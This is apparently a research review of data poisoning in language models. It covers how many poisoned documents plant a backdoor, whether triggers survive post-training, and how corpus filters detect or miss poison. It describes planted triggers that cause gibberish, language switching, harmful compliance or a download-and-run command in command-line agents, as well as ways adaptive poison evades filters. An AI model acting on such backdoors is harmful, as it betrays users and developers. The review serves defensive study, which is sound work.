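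Suppose two possible sources of data, U and V, call for different answers. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to any one event. Telling the sources apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like examples from V by changing δN of them on average. So an attacker can corrupt the answer to a harder-to-learn question by poisoning a smaller share of the data.

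Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified classification problems, but not in general. If it is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues doubled its certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a traffic-sign dataset just by training on altered copies of the images, without losing accuracy.

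The conjecture also assumes a strong attacker, who knows how the clean data are distributed and can delete examples as well as add them. Someone who posts web pages can usually only add examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the conjecture may overstate the danger of attacks on overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to corrupt many different answers at once.

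Other theorems differ on whether the count or the rate of poison matters. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor depends on the complexity of the model class but not on the amount of clean data. This fits the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues measured. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that a poison rate η can force extra error of order √(dη) on any learner, where d measures the complexity of the model class and η is below 1/d. The two results are compatible because the first describes ordinary training without a defence, while the second describes the worst data that even the best learner might face. Neither gives a usable figure for a language model, because d is enormous for large neural networks.

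The theory therefore rules out a corpus detector that needs no assumptions, and it shows that a developer able to run hundreds of models can obtain certificates for fine-tuning data. Only experiments can show how many documents it takes to poison an undefended language model, and whether the poison that attackers actually write differs measurably from ordinary text.

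## How much poison a model needs and what survives later training

Until 2024, researchers mostly poisoned language models during fine-tuning, because pretraining a model from scratch for every experiment is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chat assistants with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished assistants. For the simplest attack, a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish, 0.001% was enough.

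In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. Such claims compete with more accurate text on some topics than on others. Among the medical concepts counted in the paper's supplementary figures, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often in the Pile, a public collection of training text, while names of specific medications are among the rarest. A thousand false documents might therefore be a negligible share of the training text about strokes but most of the text about an obscure drug, a difference that a poison rate for the whole corpus does not show.

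If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are fairly safe. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need 10 billion poisoned tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, or about 6 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters at all. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio an earlier study had recommended for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

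They used Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor and measured its success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a language model gives the tokens w₁ … wₘ of a text the probabilities p, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. For scale, a text in which every token had a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of 100. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

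The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. The percentage of poisoned data did not determine whether an attack succeeded. An attack with 100 documents failed in the smallest corpus, which had 6 billion tokens, even though they made up 0.0028% of it, about 17 times the percentage that succeeded in the largest corpus.

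The amount of clean data may still matter. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models were also trained on more data, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. More clean data might weaken the poison while a larger model learns it more easily, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. For any one model size, they varied the amount of data only fourfold.

In an experiment that needed less compute, the researchers varied the poison rate more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Across these rates, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective. A model's parameters change only once per batch,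 and the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the backdoor.

Earlier clean training did not protect models from poisoning in experiments by Souly and colleagues. They poisoned copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, four batches containing only poisoned examples produced a high attack success rate in all three copies.

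Results from Graf and colleagues allow an independent check. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one of two rival companies, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a small model at a high rate could train on almost as much poison as a large model at a low rate. The table pairs such cases. The shift is how many percentage points more often a poisoned model favoured the attacker's chosen company than a clean model of the same size did.

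| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Within each pair, the poisoning rates differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts after pretraining are close. This would be expected if the amount of poison mattered and its share of the data did not, and it extends the pattern to an attack without a trigger. The lower pair is weaker evidence, because the shift levelled off at around 20 points in all the models. As in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the comparison is also limited because the larger model had more clean data.

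### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Here they could keep the model fixed and increase the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. With n examples in total and β of them poisoned, this curve fitted the results:

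attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate constant as n grows, 0.86^β · log n has to stay the same. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5/3 times that of 1,000, so the attacker needs

log(5/3) ÷ log(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4

more poisoned examples for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their results in the range they studied, so the curve is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

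Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a different fine-tuning backdoor, largely regardless of dataset size (1,000 to 10,000 examples) or model size (1 to 8 billion parameters).

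These thresholds depend on how the developer trains the model. In one set of tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The finding that 250 documents were enough in pretraining also comes from one backdoor and one training set-up, and the true threshold there could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

### What clean training removes

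Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models. The 250-document result therefore applies to pretrained models, which developers normally train further before release.

The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more informative about finished assistants. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger after both stages of post-training. A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did on clean models. A third attack had no trigger and biased the model towards certain products and false facts, and this bias also survived post-training.

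The exception was a backdoor meant to make the assistant comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their output, but often by making it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. Safety training may also have counteracted this backdoor, because it teaches the model to refuse the requests that the poison teaches it to answer. Nothing in ordinary post-training data would similarly teach a model not to produce gibberish after a trigger that the data never include.

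Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training. But Hubinger's group planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data, so the two studies differ in both the amount of poison and the stage of training at which it was added.

A small experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the idea that contradiction matters. They took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose training data so well. Safety training can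 target only the harmful behaviours that the developer has anticipated.

Clean data that did not target the behaviour removed backdoors more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poison, the backdoor's success rate declined gradually. The decline depended on how they had spread the poison across batches, even though every version started at almost 100%. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a test right after poisoning doesn't show how long a backdoor will last. In fine-tuning, it took 100,000 clean examples to remove the Llama backdoor almost completely.

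### A planted command in a working agent

In a harder test of persistence, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them with clean data to work as command-line agents. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was ordinary text, a company's name in a file path, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant.

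The table gives results after all three stages of post-training, at a 0.1% poison rate. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with the command at least once in 32 tries | Share of single tries with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Company name in a file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
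| Company name in a file path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command. Hu and colleagues counted commands in the agents' output without running them, but a second language model judged that at least 93% of those it checked would have worked.

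The difference between the triggers is hard to interpret because the prompts also differed. The company name appeared in requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a program is a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had excluded download and installation requests. To check that the command appeared only with the trigger, they tested ordinary command-line tasks and the rare-string prompts without the string. They did not report testing the set-up requests with a different file path, so part of the 92.7% could come from the type of request rather than the company's name.

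Post-training did little to weaken either backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had worked on only 30.2% before post-training, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable, which means a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated how often the trigger would work after post-training.

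The style of the poison made a large difference. The results in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues used imitation conversations instead, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the file-path trigger and from 10.5% to zero for the rare string. Zhang and colleagues used imitation conversations in all their attacks, so their results may understate what survives post-training.

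### Count and rate in the agent experiments

In this corpus, a poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so there were roughly 500,000 of them.

Their main experiments cannot separate count from rate, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. For that, the amount of clean data has to change while the amount of poison stays the same. Hu and colleagues did this in a few additional runs, in which smaller models had smaller corpora. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on these shares of prompts:

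| Model size | Corpus | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither count nor rate explains these figures, since the count is the same in all three rows and the highest rate goes with the lowest success. The middle result is also higher than any of the three main runs at that model size, which used ten times as many documents. Random variation could account for most of the pattern, because each row is a single training run, and in the main experiments success with the rare string varied from 3.8% to 20.0% between runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model.

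In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack never worked with 250 documents, whatever the model size or trigger. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because these documents are short, and 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens. The test with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is a closer match to Souly and colleagues' experiment. With that much poison, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, and both triggers had almost no effect in the smaller models.

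It is also unclear whether the amount of poison a model needs is better measured in tokens or documents. Souly and colleagues kept the average length of their documents constant, so their results are consistent with a threshold in either unit. The difference would matter to an attacker who can post text in only a fixed number of places.

### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

In the agent experiments, attack success at a 0.1% poisoning rate rose with model size. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference at the same rate, less of the resulting shift survived clean fine-tuning in the larger model. The shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their 65-million-parameter model, leaving about 40%, and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, leaving about 14%.

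The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the model sizes they tested hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues measured most of the decline between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the shift after fine-tuning rose slightly at all three poison rates (for example, from 0.9 to 2.6 points at the 0.1% rate). These increases may be noise, but they are no evidence of a decline in the size range that both studies cover.

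The amount of poison can't explain the decline either. Graf and colleagues' larger models were trained on more poison at any given poisoning rate and still kept less of its effect. They also kept less when the amounts were nearly equal. In the earlier table, with about 2.7 million poisoned tokens each, the smaller model kept 7.4 points and the larger one kept 2.7.

Differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues tested their pretrained models in the same format as the poison but their fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison had not used, so the change of format could have caused some of the loss they attribute to fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the chat format at every stage, so their pretrained models did badly and fine-tuning appeared to strengthen the backdoor. They also counted a success if at least one of 32 tries worked, which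 inflates their figures, although the success rate on single tries also rose with size.

The attackers' goals differed too, but that can't be the whole explanation. Clean post-training data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. A general preference has no trigger, so training on any balanced comparison of companies might weaken it. Yet the general bias towards certain products that Zhang and colleagues planted in models of up to 7 billion parameters survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

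The variety of the poison may matter more. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At a 0.1% rate, their largest model was trained on 52 million tokens of poison, so each text must have appeared more than 10,000 times. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style across about 500,000 documents so that the backdoor would work in new contexts. A larger model may be more likely to memorise the wording of a text repeated thousands of times, and what it learns that way may not carry over to a new format. But Graf and colleagues' pretrained models also showed the preference on questions that were not in their training data, so they had learned more than the wording. Neither group changed the variety of the poison while keeping everything else the same.

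The other experiments don't settle whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In Souly and colleagues' pretrained models, the gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that reveals prompts, but saw no clear trend for the other attacks. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest only 14. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of being less fully trained.

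### Complex behaviours, larger models and longer clean training

All the backdoors described here produce simple outputs: gibberish, a change of language, a copied prompt, compliance or one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not show that an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to its situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a coding agent edits. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

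A backdoor that produces a specific command may need more poison to survive post-training than one that produces gibberish. In Zhang and colleagues' assistants, the gibberish backdoor clearly survived with 1 million poisoned tokens. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, 10 million tokens made a rare string trigger the planted command on only 0.8% of prompts. The models, the post-training and the style of the poison also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

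The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable because they saw no sign of the trend levelling off. But three model sizes are weak evidence about models so much larger.

The amount of clean data between poisoned documents may be as important as model size. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly, one would appear every 24 million tokens in Souly and colleagues' smallest corpus, every billion in their largest, and every 40 billion in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, so if the gaps are long enough, the effect of each poisoned document might fade before the next one appears. The experiments showed no sign of this with gaps of a billion tokens, but none of these studies tested longer ones.

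Researchers have also tested only short periods of clean training after the last poisoned document. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia for at least 1,700 steps, about 1% of the model's original training. Hu and colleagues used 200 single-turn tasks for reinforcement learning, which provides little evidence about agents that train on long and varied work. Many developers now give high-quality data more weight in a stage between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

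To study these questions at full scale, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several known rates in their own large training runs and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would require little extra computing power, because the developers are training the models anyway.

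## Experiments on finding poison in a training corpus

Since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a developer would ideally remove them before training. At that stage the developer does not yet have a misbehaving model to examine, so a detector has to work from the text itself or from its effect on another model.

### How detectors choose what to flag

Outlier tests turn each training example into a vector (a list of numbers) and flag the vectors that lie apart from the rest. Two well-known versions from 2018 were designed for classifiers and take their vectors from inside a model already trained on the suspect data. In one of these, activation clustering, by Chen and others, the defender splits the vectors of all examples with the same label into two groups. If an attacker has added a patch to some pictures of cats and labelled them "dog", the model labels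 real dogs by their features and the poisoned pictures by the patch, so the poisoned pictures tend to form a small group of their own.

Spectral signatures, by Tran and others, give every example a score. If hᵢ is the vector of example i, μ is the average vector for its label and v is the direction in which the vectors vary most, then

score(i) = ( (hᵢ − μ) · v )²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works when the trigger shifts all the poisoned vectors in the same direction, strongly enough to determine v. A few hundred documents among hundreds of millions would contribute almost nothing to the overall variation, so v would more likely reflect an ordinary difference such as language or subject. Pretraining text also has no labels, and a trial training run would be very expensive. Researchers can instead take the vectors from a ready-made encoder,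 but an encoder that has never seen the poison has not learned to react to the trigger.

Perplexity filters need only a language model trained on other data. They use it to score how hard each document is to predict, and drop documents that score above a threshold. Gibberish scores high, but the fluent prose that Hu and colleagues used as poison should score like any other prose. Legitimate but unusual text, such as a table or a page in a rare language, can also score high.

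A defender can also use a language model to judge each example against written criteria. The model can take into account an example's meaning, which perplexity does not measure, but it usually processes examples one at a time or in small batches, and the criteria must give some indication of what to look for.

Other filters look for a pattern that many documents share. The simplest compares word counts in the suspect data with those in a trusted reference set, and flags documents containing words that are unexpectedly common. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried this on a published dataset in which every poisoned example contained the same odd word. It flagged every poisoned example and no others. A judge given no information about the attack also flagged every poisoned example, along with 6% of the rest, which had no trigger but were objectionable for other reasons.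 Crude poison is therefore fairly easy to find, at least in a small dataset.

### Ordinary-looking poison in crowdsourced data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on poison that resembles normal contributions, consisting of sensible exchanges on the same subject as the clean data. Their attacker adds 100 such examples to a fine-tuning set of 5,040 clean ones to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mathematics questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

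The researchers applied each of three text outlier detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) to the instructions alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs. They also had a language model judge the complete pairs on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. They set the outlier detectors to flag 2% of the examples, which is about the true share of poison, a figure a real defender wouldn't know.

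Furukawa and Oprea write that most settings detected no poison, though their figures show this for five of the ten. The best setting, CVDD on responses alone, had a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. The language model judge found 4.1% of the poison, and its precision of 1.7% was slightly lower than that of flagging examples at random.

When DATE was run on instructions alone, its recall was 40% and its precision was 2%. It flagged about 100 instructions, so it must have found about two of roughly five poisoned ones. The researchers had removed duplicates before running the detectors, so the 100 poisoned examples apparently contained only about five distinct instructions. Removing duplicates may therefore have hidden a useful clue, and a filter that counted repeated instructions might have done better than any of the outlier tests.

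### Looking for what the poison has in common

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *TraceGuard* that an attacker can disguise each poisoned example but still needs the examples to push the model in the same direction. Their filter looks for signs of this shared effect in image-text datasets. It runs before training and doesn't require knowledge of the attack, its target or the poison rate.

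TraceGuard calculates six features for each pair. One measures how often its phrases recur in the corpus, and the other five compare images with text. For example, if an attacker attaches the same false description to pictures of many different things, each picture will have a description unlike those of similar pictures. Let N(i) be the k pictures most similar to picture i, and let e(y) be the vector for text y, scaled to length one. Then

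support(i) = (1/k) Σ e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ), summed over the pictures j in N(i)

Low support makes a pair suspicious. TraceGuard ranks the corpus by several combinations of the features and looks for examples near the top of more than one ranking. It then checks whether those examples share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. This check can find poison that ranked lower and exclude clean examples that ranked high by chance.

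Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The strongest competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When Li and colleagues trained models on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 configurations, although one of those attacks had hardly worked without a filter. For one attack, removing the same number of examples at random left a success rate above 87%, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard, so removing data does not in itself explain the result.

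High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in one attack, which still succeeded about 94% of the time. In a separate check on this attack, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues also report three kinds of failure. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poison rates they tried between zero and 5%. Even 1% would be a very high rate for a web-scale corpus, so this failure may be the most serious limit for pretraining.

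Attackers who know how the filter works can also adapt to it. In one test, adapted poison reduced recall to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, adaptation reduced recall to 1% but also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. The second result supports the reasoning behind TraceGuard, since hiding the common effect weakened the attack, but the first shows that adapting to the filter doesn't always weaken the attack.

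The third failure is that TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data in clean single-source corpora and 20% of the data in a clean mixed-source corpus. A developer therefore could not use it to learn whether an attack had taken place. It would also need substantial changes to work on ordinary text, because five of its six features require images.

### False alarms in a web-scale corpus

There appears to be no published test of a detector on a pretraining-sized corpus that contains known poison. Graf and colleagues consider pretraining corpora the hardest to vet, and note that few researchers have studied even attacks on them. Until someone runs such a test, researchers have to calculate estimates for web-scale data from error rates in small experiments.

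If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would contain about 260 million of them. If 250 were poisoned, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would find nearly all the poisoned documents but also flag about 260,000 clean ones.

If the developer drops everything flagged, the corpus loses only 0.1% of its content. But investigating the flagged documents at five minutes each would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would produce 10 million false alarms, and the work would take about 460 years.

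A second detector could reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag only about 260 clean documents, along with 245 poisoned ones. But two detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same unusual documents, so the real improvement would be smaller.

For a developer who drops the flagged text, recall matters more than precision. If an attack needs 250 documents to work and the filter removes a share R of them, the attacker must plant

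250 ÷ (1 − R)

documents. A recall of 99% raises the requirement to 25,000. With a recall of 38.8%, the best that Furukawa and Oprea measured, about 410 would be enough. If the detector doesn't respond to this kind of poison at all, the requirement remains 250. Researchers measure recall on attacks they already have, so a published figure of 99% may say little about an attack that nobody has described.

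A filter with a low false-positive rate can also remove useful text unevenly. If most of the flagged documents share a source or subject, a developer could lose much of the useful text from that source or on that subject while losing only 0.1% of the corpus. Li and colleagues raise this concern about their own filter and warn that removing a document does not prove that its contributor meant harm.

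### The cost of screening trillions of tokens

Computing cost is not a serious obstacle to the simpler methods. By the usual rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. If the detector has M parameters, the model in training has N, and the corpus has D tokens, then

cost of screening ÷ cost of training ≈ 2MD ÷ 6ND = M ÷ 3N

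Reading a whole training corpus once with an 8-billion-parameter detector would add about a fifth to the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model, but less than 0.3% for a trillion-parameter model. These proportions don't depend on the size of the corpus. For 10 trillion tokens, the detector would need 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would take about 111,000 hours, which would cost roughly $220,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

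A more capable judge costs more. If the judge were as large as the model being trained, reading the corpus would add a third to the training cost, and any written reasoning would add more. A developer could save money by sending the judge only the documents that a cheap filter had flagged, but the judge would never receive poison that the filter missed, so the combined recall could not exceed the filter's.

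Methods that compare documents with one another are harder to scale. A corpus of 10 billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to check directly. Li and colleagues used an approximate search for similar examples in corpora of more than 30,000 items. In their tests, the time for encoding and initial scoring grew roughly in proportion to corpus size, up to about 600,000 examples. Ten billion documents is about 17,000 times as many, and nobody has shown that the method would remain as accurate, or that its running time would grow at the same rate, at that size.

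The original forms of activation clustering and spectral signatures would require at least one additional training run. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector would require far too much compute, since it used 100,000 trained classifiers in each experiment. The feasible methods are therefore those that score documents separately or count simple patterns.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these detectors have difficulty finding poison that does not display the behaviour it causes. A dataset's effects may not be observable from its individual examples, but most methods for interpreting data examine examples individually (lecture at MIT on what datasets teach models, 2026).

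One case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and others described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the data acquires the preference, even after filters have removed every reference to owls. This is data poisoning only if someone does it deliberately, as an attacker who supplied synthetic data could.

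Cloud and others also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if teacher and student started from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, on any subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A content filter could therefore remove all mention of a trait without stopping the transfer.

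The dependence on a common starting point seemed to limit the danger. When Cloud and others trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, a model from a different family, the effect almost disappeared. Nief and others (2026) found that it also disappeared when the instructions given to the model differed between training and testing. They argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Egan and colleagues found the effect in every task they tested, but they used LoRA throughout, so their results do not rule this out. In two of their tasks, the preference was weak until they made the test questions resemble the training format, which fits Nief and others' finding about changed instructions.

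*Phantom Transfer* shows that a preference can pass between unrelated models through training data. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model that favoured a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday prompts. They removed every answer in which a list of about 100 search patterns or a language model judge found a trace of the target. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers from Google's Gemma 3 still made it favour the target.

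The researchers then applied defences, some of them unrealistically strong. In the "informed" versions below, the judge knew the target and the attack method, and the word count used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference. The figures show how often the fine-tuned models named the target when asked for a favourite, averaged over four targets. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

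| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 57% | 60% |
| Word count | 56% | 63% |
| Word count, informed | 60% | 61% |
| Language model judge | 59% | 54% |
| Language model judge, informed | 52% | 50% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 39% | 33% |

The word counts and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, about as often as they flagged clean ones. Draganov and colleagues call even the strongest reductions marginal. That is fair for the judges, but rewriting nearly halved the average for GPT-4.1 Mini. A developer can also rewrite every document without having to detect which are poisoned.

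Activation clustering and spectral signatures, applied to vectors from a ready-made text encoder, also failed to stop the attack. However, every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and an outlier test needs a clean majority for comparison. These failures therefore provide little evidence about how such tests would perform when poison is rare.

The amount of poison required also limits who could use the attack. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The effect therefore depended on the share of poison rather than the count, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Someone who posts a few hundred web pages could not poison such a large share of a pretraining corpus, but a company that supplied a whole fine-tuning dataset could poison that much of it. The strength of the effect was also hard to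 predict. With data from the same teacher, the attack made Qwen3-14B name Ronald Reagan in 96% of tests and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma 4 named them in 6% and 38%. Draganov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they did not formally test whether human readers would notice the poison.

### Behaviour that the data never contain

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden response during pretraining. They wanted to let dataset owners check whether someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same technique. They chose a secret prompt and response, neither of which appeared in the training data. An optimiser then searched for text that would change a model's parameters in a similar way to training on the secret pair itself.

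Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to make the secret detectable in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest model, the probability of such a strong result without the poison was below 10⁻⁵⁵. A search of the corpus for the planted response would have found no matches.

Unlike the answers in *Phantom Transfer*, this poison is easy to see, because the optimiser produced jumbled text. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would work too, but the evidence for this is less clear. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but no figure for clean text. Ordinary English can have a perplexity of about 8.6 under a good language model, so the number is probably a logarithm, which would mean a perplexity of over 5,000. The experiment therefore shows that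 a model can learn a behaviour that does not appear in its training data, but not that an attacker can plant one this way without leaving conspicuous text. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the poison less visible.

A model can also infer a behaviour from examples that are individually harmless. Betley and others showed in 2025 that training on insecure computer code could make a model misbehave much more broadly, and that training on facts about Hitler could make it adopt his persona. They also described inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples rather than by memorising either.

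Draganov and colleagues tested their informed filters on two datasets from this work. The judge found every poisoned example in both, with false-positive rates of 0.07% or less. The word count found all the examples about Hitler but none in the food dataset. These results are encouraging for a defender who already knows the attack. In a similar test, a judge with the codebook for a hidden encoding identified all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Neither test shows whether a judge would recognise such data without being told what to look for, which is the problem a developer faces.

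Generalisation also makes it harder to search a corpus for a known trigger. *Lilith* (2026) reports that a backdoor trained with one trigger can respond to a family of other triggers that were absent from the training data. An investigator who saw one of these other triggers activate the backdoor might search the corpus for it and find no matches, even though the corpus contained the poisoned documents.

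### Defences that do not need to know the trait

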